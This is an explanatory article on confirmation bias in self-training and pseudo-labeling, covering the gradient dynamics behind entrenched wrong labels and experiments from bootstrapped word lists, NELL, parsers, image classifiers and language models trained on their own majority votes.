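# Confirmation bias in self-training and pseudo-labeling

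## What self-training is and what is meant by confirmation bias

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model learns from labels that it, or an earlier version of it, assigned to unlabeled data. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few examples that have trusted labels with many that have none. The best-known failure of self-training is confirmation bias, in which the model fits its own wrong labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct.

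CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including deer and horses. Suppose that people have labeled only 500 of them. A network can train on those 500, guess a label for each of the other 49,500, and then train again on all 50,000. The second round uses a hundred times as many pictures, but many of the guesses will be wrong, and nothing in the data marks which ones. The number of wrong guesses depends on the first network. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) reports that a network trained on only 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 pictures misclassified 46% of the test pictures, compared with 6% for a network that had all 50,000 labels. At a 46% error rate, the first set of guesses would contain more than 20,000 errors. If the network tends to mistake deer for horses, the next round will train it on thousands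 of deer labeled "horse".

A gold label is a label from a trusted source outside the model, such as a human annotator. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and that is then used in training as if it were true.

### The loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the method, give its generic form, which amounts to five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the gold-labeled examples.
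2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabeled examples.
3. Select some of these predictions, usually the most confident, and add them to the training set as pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unlabeled examples remain, or until no prediction qualifies for selection.

The selection in step 3 keeps out bad guesses and leaves examples for later rounds. Amini and colleagues point out that if the classifier labeled everything in the first round, there would be nothing left to label and the retrained classifier would perform just like the original. The usual filter is a confidence threshold, which is awkward to set. A low threshold admits more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on confidence scores that a small gold-labeled set can easily distort.

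Versions of the loop also differ in how long a pseudo-label lasts. In the generic form, a selected example leaves the unlabeled pool and keeps its label. Other versions label every example at once and keep revising the labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), for example, recompute the labels after each epoch (a full pass through the data) in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. With revision, a wrong label can be replaced if the model changes its prediction.

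People use self-training because gold labels take money and expert time, while unlabeled data is often plentiful. It also often works. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) had only 100 gold-labeled images of handwritten digits and cut a network's test error from 21.89% to 16.15% by adding pseudo-labels for the remaining images.

### Labels, scores and losses

For each input, a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

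$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a deer and outputs logits of 2 for "horse", 1 for "deer" and 0 for "cat". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A hard pseudo-label assigns 1 to the most probable class, "horse", and 0 to the other two. A soft pseudo-label keeps all three probabilities, including the 0.24 for "deer".

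Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the prediction lies from the label. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. For a label $\tilde{y}$ it is

$$\ell = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \tilde{y}_c \log p_c$$

With a hard label, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the named class, regardless of where the label came from. In the example above, the gold label "deer" gives a loss of 1.41 and training will raise the deer probability, whereas the hard pseudo-label "horse" gives a loss of 0.41 and training will raise the horse probability instead.

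What does depend on its origin, in many methods, is its weight. Lee averaged the loss over the gold-labeled examples, averaged it separately over the pseudo-labeled ones, and added the two:

$$L = \bar{\ell}_{\text{gold}} + \alpha(t)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{pseudo}}$$

In the basic version, the coefficient $\alpha(t)$ stays at zero until $t = 100$ and then rises steadily to 3 at $t = 600$, so the network learns from gold labels alone before it starts learning from its own guesses. Lee warned that a coefficient that is too large disturbs learning even on the gold-labeled data, while one that is too small wastes the unlabeled data. Without this weighting, the guesses dominate training because they far outnumber the gold labels. Arazo and colleagues note that with 500 gold labels on CIFAR-10 and batches of 100 images, a batch contains about one gold label.

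Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions at 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Any method that selects pseudo-labels by confidence depends on this match, because an overconfident model will give some wrong labels enough confidence to be selected.

### Teachers, students and consistency

The model that assigns the pseudo-labels is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. In the five-step loop, the teacher is the classifier from the previous round. In Lee's method, one network is both teacher and student, since it recomputes its pseudo-labels at every weight update.

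A related technique, consistency regularization, asks for the same prediction on differently altered versions of one input. If someone mirrors a photograph or shifts it by two pixels, it still shows the same animal, so a good classifier should give the same answer. Training can reward this agreement without knowing the right class. Tarvainen and Valpola write the extra term as the average squared distance between two predictions,

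$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x,\theta',\eta') - f(x,\theta,\eta)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the student and the teacher, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are the random alterations that each of them receives. Researchers usually count consistency regularization and pseudo-labeling as two families of method. For present purposes the border matters little: in both, the training target comes from a model's own output, and that output may be wrong.

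### Where the method and the name come from

Self-training is about as old as machine pattern recognition. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analyzed a machine that detects an unknown pattern occurring at random times. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and proved that this "untaught" version does not converge to the best detector but performs almost as well in any practical case. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) calls self-training probably the earliest idea for using unlabeled data in classification, and lists self-learning, self-labeling and decision-directed learning as other names for it.

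Thirty years after Scudder, Yarowsky applied the method to language with notable success in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995). The task was to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "plant" meaning a living thing or a factory. He collected 7,538 occurrences of "plant" and labeled only those near "life" (82) or "manufacturing" (106). A classifier trained on these 2% learned further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment" nearby, labeled the occurrences it classified with high confidence, and was trained again. The procedure averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve words. The same kind of classifier trained on hand-labeled text reached 96.1%, but only the self-trained version used the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document.

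Yarowsky's program returned an example to the unlabeled pool whenever its confidence fell below the threshold. He found the process mostly self-correcting, but warned that some strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". He tried to prevent this by widening the window of surrounding words and randomly varying the threshold. Zhu also warned, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* (2007 version), that a classification mistake can reinforce itself.

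Lee's 2013 paper brought the method to deep neural networks in a simple form, without a threshold, and established the term "pseudo-label". The phrase "confirmation bias" came into use a few years later. In 2017, Tarvainen and Valpola applied it to a network that serves as its own teacher. If training gives too much weight to the network's own targets, they argued, the penalty for contradicting those targets exceeds the penalty for misclassifying gold-labeled examples, and the network stops learning anything new. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) repeats this account and adds that such a network keeps predicting the same targets. Between these two papers, Arazo and colleagues made the bias their main subject and showed that fairly simple changes to training reduce it.

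More recently, self-training has returned in language models. Here the training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure makes those with higher rewards more likely. The model under training is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it is a rollout. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the most reliable rewards come from reference answers, proof checkers or programs that test the output, but these restrict training to problems that have such a check. Several groups therefore derive the reward from the model's own rollouts, for example by rewarding the most common final answer, which then serves as a pseudo-label. Wilson and colleagues report that this kind of training often recovers most of the gain from true rewards, but sometimes improves a model and then ruins it. The survey *Scaling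 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) applies the older term "confirmation bias" to the errors that such voting entrenches.

### What the name covers

Arazo and colleagues define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. Overfitting means learning the particular labels in the training set, including the errors, rather than the pattern that would hold for new examples. They say this makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions and harder to change later, and they mention "noise accumulation" as another name for the bias. A model has confirmation bias in this sense only if its mistakes enter its training data and are reinforced by further training.

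Confirmation bias differs from ordinary label noise because the model itself produces the wrong labels. When annotators mislabel 5% of a set of photographs, those errors exist before training starts, and nothing the model learns will alter them. Wrong pseudo-labels occur where the model is weak, and they change as the model changes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop in language models. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the reward makes that answer more likely in later rollouts, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

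*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tested the distinction by tracking the answers of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as it trained on its own majority votes. The model ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem, whereas random noise would have left its wrong answers scattered. Its reward rose throughout, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline in another small model on competition mathematics, where nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start.

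These failures are not typical. An error that originates in the model can still do little damage if it is specific to one problem, because training adds up the effects of many problems and unrelated errors tend to cancel. Wilson and colleagues find that the errors largely cancel in the five language models they measured. Errors that depend on the learner therefore make a self-reinforcing loop possible but not certain.

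Confirmation bias in self-training is named after a human bias but differs from it. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes the human bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs or expectations. In both cases, an earlier conclusion shapes what later counts as evidence. But a person with this bias is selective about evidence that exists independently of them, whereas in self-training the evidence is the model's own earlier prediction, reused as a training label.

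Language models can also show the human kind of confirmation bias. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a puzzle from psychology in which the player tries to discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and learning whether each one fits. The models often proposed triples that agreed with their current hypothesis when a triple that might refute it would have been more useful. Telling the models to look for counterexamples raised the average rate at which they discovered the rule from 42% to 56%. This bias affects which tests a model chooses while working on a problem, and it can appear in a model that has never trained on its own labels.

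## How a wrong guess becomes a confident one

Gradient descent trains a neural network by moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the label is the network's own guess, this raises the network's confidence in that guess, whether it is right or wrong.

### One example, one gradient

Softmax makes the logarithm of each probability equal to $z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Since the entries of a label $\tilde y$ sum to one, the cross-entropy loss becomes

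$$\ell = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_c \tilde y_c z_c$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is the softmax probability $p_k$, and the derivative of the second is the label entry $\tilde y_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \tilde y_k$$

The gradient on the logits is the prediction minus the label. Multiplying this difference by a matrix that describes how the logits respond to each weight gives the gradient on the weights. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a wrong label affects the gradient only through this difference.

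Suppose the label is a hard pseudo-label, meaning the model's own top class $k$. A step of size $\eta$ raises the logit of $k$ by $\eta(1-p_k)$ and lowers the logit of every other class $c$ by $\eta p_c$. The lead of $k$ over $c$ therefore grows by $\eta(1-p_k+p_c)$, which is always positive.

Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a deer as either A, "horse", or B, "deer". It gives A a probability of 0.60, so the pseudo-label is A. With two classes, $p_A = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's logit minus B's. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits toward the pseudo-label increases $d$ by $2(1-p_A)$.

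| Step | $p_A$ before | Lead before | Added | Lead after | $p_A$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.405 | 0.800 | 1.205 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 1.205 | 0.461 | 1.666 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.841 | 1.666 | 0.318 | 1.984 | 0.879 |

In three steps, the probability of the wrong class rises from 0.60 to 0.77, then 0.84, then 0.88. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so the numbers would be the same whatever the photograph showed.

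### What the loop needs besides its own predictions

If the label is a soft copy of the current prediction, then $\tilde y = p$ and the gradient is zero. Self-training therefore drifts only when the target differs from the prediction, as it nearly always does in practice.

Hard labels are the most extreme way to make a target more confident than the prediction, since they round 0.60 up to 1. Sharpening is milder. It divides the logits by a temperature below 1 before softmax, which moves probability toward the top class. At a temperature of 0.5, a prediction of 0.60 becomes a target of 0.69, and the push on class A's logit is 0.09 instead of 0.40. As the temperature falls to zero, the soft label becomes the hard one, as *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) notes. The paper favors soft labels, arguing that hard ones hide the teacher's uncertainty and make errors build up faster.

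Stale predictions also create a gap between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher gave A 0.60 at the end of the last epoch, and the student has since come down to 0.45, on the correct side of the decision boundary. The old soft label now pulls the student back up toward 0.60. This can undo the student's correction, though it can't push confidence in A beyond the teacher's.

Consistency regularization alters the input so that the model's prediction can differ from the label it trains on. Many current image methods take the label from the model's prediction on a lightly altered picture and train on a heavily altered copy. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, examined three of these methods. They found that, after some initial training, the two versions got the same top class in more than 80% of the unlabeled examples that the methods used, so for those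 examples the model was again training on its own top class.

The drift toward confidence can also help. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, took an image classifier trained on clean photographs and adapted it to corrupted ones without labels. Soft pseudo-labels cut its error score from 69.5 to 60.1, while hard ones cut it to 53.8. The drift reinforces right guesses as well as wrong ones, and a decent starting model makes more right ones. Arazo and colleagues had found that soft labels did better than hard ones when training from a small gold-labeled set. But they also penalized uncertain predictions, because soft labels alone gave such weak guidance that the network could get stuck, and this penalty also pushed the network toward confidence.

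### The link to entropy minimization

That penalty goes back to Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Their starting point is that unlabeled data carries no information about the labels unless one assumes some relation between the two. They assume that the classes are well separated, so that a good classifier should rarely be in doubt. Entropy measures that doubt,

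$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

and is zero when one class has all the probability. Their method minimizes the usual loss on gold-labeled examples plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the predictions on unlabeled ones. They show that self-training corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

With two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the lead $d$ is $-d\,p_A(1-p_A)$. Gradient descent therefore makes a positive lead larger and a negative lead more negative, which moves every prediction further from 0.5, as hard pseudo-labels do. This loss has the same value as the cross-entropy between a prediction and a soft copy of itself. The soft copy gave no gradient because training held it fixed, but here the target changes with the prediction.

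Near a tie, a hard label pushes the prediction much harder than entropy minimization does. At a probability of 0.51, the hard-label push is 0.49 and the entropy push is about 0.01. At 0.60 they are 0.40 and 0.10, and the entropy push is stronger only above about 0.78. Entropy minimization therefore leaves near-ties almost unchanged, so other examples can determine which way they go, while a hard label immediately pushes them toward the current guess. Mishra and colleagues make this point about the start of training, when most predictions are uncertain, and call the resulting early errors "hardly recoverable". They also connect it to calibration. On one image dataset, the largest logits for wrong classes were about 7.5 under ordinary training and nearly 12.5 under self-training.

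How closely self-training matches entropy minimization depends on how often the labels are recomputed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that, for a linear classifier and a simplified entropy loss, relabeling after every step produces exactly the same sequence of weights as minimizing the entropy. A method that trains for many steps before relabeling does not follow that sequence exactly.

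Grandvalet and Bengio recommend a $\lambda$ below 1, or one that rises slowly, as Lee's coefficient later did. They chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out gold labels, which limited the harm when their assumption was false. In one artificial dataset, for example, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster of points. Testing led them to a $\lambda$ close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the gold labels alone.

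### Shared weights spread the error

The table treats one photograph as if it had its own logits, but all inputs share the network's weights. A training step on input $x$ therefore changes the logits of another input $x'$, by approximately

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,\bigl(p(x)-\tilde y(x)\bigr)$$

Here $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two inputs depend on its weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a version of this formula to study how training a language model on one prompt affects its response to another. In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) treats $K$ as a measure of similarity. Depending on the pair of examples, learning one can be nearly as good as learning the other, make almost no difference to the other, or lower the model's confidence on it.

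Suppose the model gives A a probability of only 0.45 on a second deer photograph, and so correctly labels it "deer". Suppose also that a training step on the first photograph moves the second one's logits half as far. The first step in the table then adds 0.40 to A's lead of −0.20 on the second photograph, which raises the probability of A to 0.55. At the next relabeling, the model labels this photograph "horse" too, and from then on training on either photograph raises the probability of A on the other.

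Chen and colleagues describe how even a mostly accurate model can get worse this way. Their classifier can use a feature that determines the class and a spurious one that is unrelated to it. It classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence, so their gradients are close to zero and they hardly constrain the weights. Most of the gradient comes from a small group of uncertain examples, whose predictions become more confident when the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. Training therefore increases the weight on that feature, even though the loss was already small.

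But if most of the similar photographs had been confidently labeled "deer", they would have pulled the first one back to that label. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports an experiment in which self-training was more likely to correct a mislabeled example the closer it lay to a correctly labeled one. Changing the network can also limit the spread of wrong labels. Amini and colleagues describe a design in which one output layer produces the pseudo-labels and a separate one trains on them, so a wrong label can affect the layer that produced it only through the weights the two layers share.

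### Pseudo-labels outvote gold labels

Pseudo-labels count in proportion to their number unless a method reweights the loss, as Lee did. If 500 of 50,000 pictures have gold labels and the rest have pseudo-labels, the pseudo-labels together have 99 times the weight of the gold labels.

The effect on a single group of pictures is easy to work out. Imagine 40 deer photographs so alike that the model must give them all the same prediction. Ten have the gold label "deer" and 30 have the pseudo-label "horse". The gradients cancel when

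$$10\,p_A = 30\,(1-p_A)$$

which gives $p_A = 0.75$. The next relabeling calls the 30 photographs horses again, and the ten correct labels have changed nothing. If each gold label counts four times, the balance moves to $30/70$, or 0.43, and all 30 pseudo-labels flip to "deer". Arazo and colleagues get this effect by putting a minimum number of gold-labeled examples in every batch. They prefer that to multiplying the gold-label loss because it gives more frequent corrections rather than larger ones.

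In a real network the gold labels may have even less influence than the count suggests. The ten photographs differ at least slightly from the others, so a large network can learn them individually. Once it does, $p - y$ is near zero on those ten, and they have little further effect on its predictions for the rest. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained on partly random labels. The gradients from correctly labeled examples dominate at first but shrink as the model fits those examples, and the gradients from mislabeled examples then dominate. When they flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled pictures and only later memorized the wrong labels. Those wrong labels were random, though. When a model's own mistakes agree with one another, the correct labels have less of an early period in which to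 dominate.

### Frequent classes become more frequent

A classifier usually has a bias for each class, a number added to that class's logit on every input. The gradient for class A's bias, averaged over the unlabeled data, is the mean predicted probability of A minus the share of pseudo-labels that are A. Hard labels can make these two numbers very different.

Suppose a model with two classes gives class A a probability of 0.55 on 80% of the inputs and 0.45 on the other 20%. The mean probability of A is 0.53, but 80% of the pseudo-labels are A. One gradient step of size 1 on the biases alone raises A's logit relative to the other class's by 0.54 on every input. This moves A's probability from 0.45 to 0.58 on the inputs that were labeled as the other class, so every pseudo-label is now A.

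This can happen even when the data contains no more horses than deer. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that FixMatch, a widely used image method, produced strongly uneven pseudo-labels even when both the gold-labeled and the unlabeled sets were balanced, and attributes this to similarities between classes. The problem is worse when the data is uneven. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) deals with separating an object from its background in a single image, where one of the two may cover most of the pixels and so dominate every update. To counter this, its method selects the most confident pixels within each class and gives both classes the same total weight in the loss.

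Arazo and colleagues instead penalize the average prediction for departing from an expected class distribution $\pi$:

$$R_A = \sum_c \pi_c \log\frac{\pi_c}{\bar p_c}$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the mean probability of class $c$ over a batch. The penalty is zero when these averages match $\pi$ and grows without limit as any class disappears from the predictions. But it needs a reasonable guess at $\pi$. Arazo and colleagues assume that all classes are equally common, which suits CIFAR-10 but would create errors in a collection that is 95% horses.

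### Why the error stays

In the table, the amount added to the lead shrinks at every step. As $p_A$ approaches 1, the push toward A and the loss both approach 0. A wrong prediction at 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on its own pseudo-label, the same as a correct one. No term in the loss uses the true class of an unlabeled example, so a falling training loss is no evidence that the pseudo-labels are right.

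Training on the pseudo-label also counteracts any drop in $p_A$. If training on other pictures brought $p_A$ down from 0.88 to 0.70, the label would still be "horse" and the push back toward it would rise from 0.12 to 0.30. The label changes only if the other pictures bring $p_A$ below 0.5 before this push raises it again.

A gold label for the photograph would not have this problem in principle, because its gradient is largest when the model is confidently wrong. But correcting the model later takes more steps. At the start, one step on the gold label "deer" would have lowered $p_A$ from 0.60 to 0.31. After the three steps in the table, one step on the gold label lowers it only from 0.88 to 0.56, so the next pseudo-label is still "horse".

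The error is therefore easiest to stop before the model first trains on it. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have kept the guess of 0.60 out of training. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still treats such filtering as a basic defense, and covers versions whose thresholds adapt to the class or to the model's progress. The filter fails once training on other examples has raised the model's confidence in the wrong guess above the threshold. Averaging predictions over several altered copies of the input may catch some of these cases, but according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), combined predictions remain vulnerable when they share the same bias.

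## Experiments that show errors building up in classifiers and text learners

Some of the first measurements of how these errors build up come from programs of the late 1990s that compiled word lists from text. Such a program starts with a few words of one category, finds phrases that tend to surround them, and uses those phrases to find more words. Each added word is in effect a hard pseudo-label that guides the search for the next one.

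### Word lists that drift

Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, gave one of these programs 1,500 news articles about terrorism and ten seed words for locations, such as "city" and "Nicaragua". The program looked for patterns such as "headquartered in ___" and scored each one by

$$\text{score} = \frac{F}{N}\,\log_2 F$$

where $N$ is the number of different phrases that fill the blank in the articles and $F$ is the number of those it already counts as locations. It then added every phrase that filled the blank of the best pattern, rescored the patterns and chose the next one.

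The fifth pattern the program chose was "shot in ___". Twelve phrases filled the blank, and five were already on its list of locations, including Soyapango, which the program had itself added two rounds earlier. But the blank can also hold a part of the body, so the program added "head", "back" and "left side" to the list as well. These could then raise the score of other patterns that pick out body parts. Riloff and Jones describe the same problem with dates. Once some dates are on the list, the program gives higher scores to patterns that find more of them.

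To limit the damage, they added an outer loop. After each run, the program kept only the five new phrases with the best support from different patterns, discarded the rest and started again from the seeds plus the phrases kept so far. Errors still accumulated over 50 rounds of this outer loop. Riloff and Jones checked every phrase by hand and published running totals. Subtracting each total from the next gives the share of correct phrases among those added in each block of ten rounds:

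| Category | Rounds 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (web pages) | 78% | 82% | 42% | 28% | 21% |
| Job titles (web pages) | 71% | 82% | 46% | 30% | 12% |
| Locations (web pages) | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Weapons (news) | 70% | 74% | 34% | 32% | 46% |
| Locations (news) | 64% | 68% | 68% | 54% | 62% |

Feedback could explain the decline, but so could a shortage of correct phrases. The program keeps adding phrases even when few good ones remain, and news articles mention a limited number of kinds of weapon. Its accuracy would therefore fall eventually even if wrong entries didn't affect later ones. Accuracy held up best for locations, which are presumably plentiful in both collections.

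Researchers call this kind of decline semantic drift. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, credit the term to a 2007 paper by Curran and colleagues. In their example, a program building a list of women's first names adds "Iris" and "Rose", then starts adding flowers. Both words are first names, so drift can begin with a correct label that has a second meaning.

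Curran's group tried to reduce drift by growing several lists at once and letting each word join only one. They also used "stop classes", extra lists that exist only to absorb words likely to cause drift in the others. Murphy and Curran found in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* that stop classes raised the average accuracy of the top 50 words per list from 69% to 75%. This is only weak evidence of feedback, because a stop class also keeps out wrong words directly.

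McIntosh and Curran's own experiments provide better evidence. They built word lists for ten biomedical categories, such as diseases and antibodies, from 16 million research abstracts, starting with five seed words per category. Of the first 200 words their program WMEB added, 90.3% were correct, compared with 62.0% of words 801 to 1,000. The accuracy of an older program, BASILISK, fell from 76.3% to 58.3%. They then ran both programs with ten different sets of correct seed words. BASILISK's precision on the first 100 words ranged from 58.3% to 78.8%, and WMEB's from 79.3% to 93.5%. The texts were the same each time, so these differences came entirely from the seed words.

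McIntosh and Curran also built a filter that checks whether a new word resembles the latest additions more than the earliest ones, a sign of drift. It improved precision on long lists by over 10%, so a shortage of good words can't explain all the late errors.

### NELL's falling precision

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, applied the same idea to the web on a much larger scale. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010), Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues gave it 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components proposed facts using web text, tables and lists, the spelling of names, and rules that infer one fact from others. NELL accepted a proposal as a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or several components agreed on it. The components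 then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs.

NELL's design included several defenses against accumulating errors. Carlson and colleagues wanted components that make unrelated mistakes, since such components rarely produce the same wrong fact. They also made some categories mutually exclusive, and a person spent a few minutes filtering the inference rules. But NELL never removed a belief after accepting it.

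NELL ran for 67 days and accepted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges then checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

These figures imply roughly 9,000 false beliefs from the first third and 33,000 from the last. With samples of 100, a percentage can easily be off by several points, but a fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be due to chance. The paper's headline precision of 74% is an average over the whole run, so it doesn't show this decline. The study had no comparison run in which NELL did not learn from its own beliefs, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from false beliefs and how much from NELL finding the easy facts first.

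Later versions of NELL could revise their beliefs. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 NELL had over 80 million beliefs, each with a confidence, and that it removed old incorrect beliefs and learned from labels people contributed through its website.

Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Confirmation Bias*, counted right and wrong pseudo-labels separately. They matched entries between a Chinese and an English knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. They trained a model on 30% of 15,000 known matches and kept the rest for testing. At first, the model accepted any pair of entries whose learned representations were close enough. Right and wrong matches both increased from round to round, and the wrong ones included entries matched to several partners.

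Ding and colleagues then required one-to-one matches and accepted only those on which several separately trained models agreed. These changes eliminated the multiple partners, greatly reduced the other errors and made the final model clearly more accurate. Both versions started from the same known matches, so the improvement probably came from better pseudo-labels.

### Why self-training first failed and then worked for parsing

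A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Charniak (1997) had a parser label a large amount of newspaper text and then retrained it on those labels, but saw no worthwhile gain. For some years, researchers took this as a sign that self-training doesn't help parsers.

McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) got a different result in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*. Their parser proposed a list of likely structures for each sentence, and a reranker picked the best one using information the parser did not have. When they retrained the parser on the reranker's choices, the system scored 92.1% on the standard newspaper test, 1.1 points above the previous best. One explanation is that the reranker corrected some of the parser's mistakes before the parser could learn from them. In a 2008 follow-up, *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?*, McClosky and colleagues found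 that the gains were linked to new combinations of familiar words rather than to unfamiliar words, so a parser can learn which words go together even from imperfectly labeled sentences.

### Early mistakes in image classifiers

If early errors do the most damage, correcting pseudo-labels at the start of training should help more than correcting them later. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested this in *Training from a Better Start Point* with FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch that adjusts its confidence threshold for each class. They used an artificial dataset of points in two crescent-shaped classes. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with five, ten or twenty gold labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, FlexMatch corrected few of its remaining errors.

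For the timing test, Wen and colleagues grouped nearby points and spread the gold labels within each group. They added the resulting labels to FlexMatch's own predictions for five epochs, either at the start or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through training. Averaged over 20 runs, the extra labels helped most at the start. This fits the idea that early errors become entrenched. But the extra labels were mostly more accurate than the model's first guesses and may have had little or no advantage over its later ones, which could also explain the result.

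The number of gold labels also greatly affected accuracy on real photographs. FlexMatch reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels but only 59% with ten. Wen and colleagues used clustering to supply extra pseudo-labels early in training. With ten randomly chosen gold labels, average accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, but the results varied so much across only three runs that the gain could be due to chance. When they chose the ten pictures by a method designed to make the clustering more accurate, the extra pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 77% to 83%.

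In a separate check with ten random gold labels, clustering labeled only about 52% of the pictures correctly. Extra labels this inaccurate can still help a model whose first guesses are worse, but they become harmful once its own predictions improve. Wen and colleagues found that keeping them until the end of training limited accuracy.

### Unlabeled data that doesn't suit the method

Most experiments with semi-supervised learning use clean, balanced datasets. Even there, the pseudo-labels can favor some classes, as *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* found with FixMatch. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, made the data harder on purpose. They altered MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in three ways, and compared three semi-supervised methods with a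 network that used gold labels alone. With 250 randomly chosen gold labels, the average accuracies over five runs were:

| Training data | Gold labels only | Pseudo-labeling | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the digits are rare | 68.9% | 74.3% | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| Most pictures are ambiguous | 82.3% | 75.9% | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| One style of each digit dominates | 67.8% | 72.4% | 85.1% | 79.3% |

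With ambiguous digits, all three methods did worse than the network trained without the unlabeled data. Even among the FixMatch pseudo-labels that passed the confidence threshold, more than 40% were wrong at budgets of up to 200 gold labels. When half of the digits were rare, FixMatch gained almost nothing from the unlabeled data. The pseudo-labels it selected were unevenly spread across the digits, which made the rare digits even rarer in training.

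The last row of the table shows that accurate pseudo-labels can also be of limited use. When one style dominated each digit, FixMatch selected a higher share of correct pseudo-labels than on ordinary MNIST, but its test accuracy was lower. Gilhuber and colleagues attribute this to repeated training on styles the model had already learned.

Choosing more varied pictures for people to label can reduce these problems. When half of the digits were rare, this raised FixMatch from 69.0% to 90.3%, while the network trained on gold labels alone rose only from 68.9% to 79.2%. With ambiguous digits, FixMatch improved to 78.2% but remained below the network trained on gold labels alone, which reached 83.8%. Better gold labels can thus cover cases a model has missed, but they help less when the pictures are unclear.

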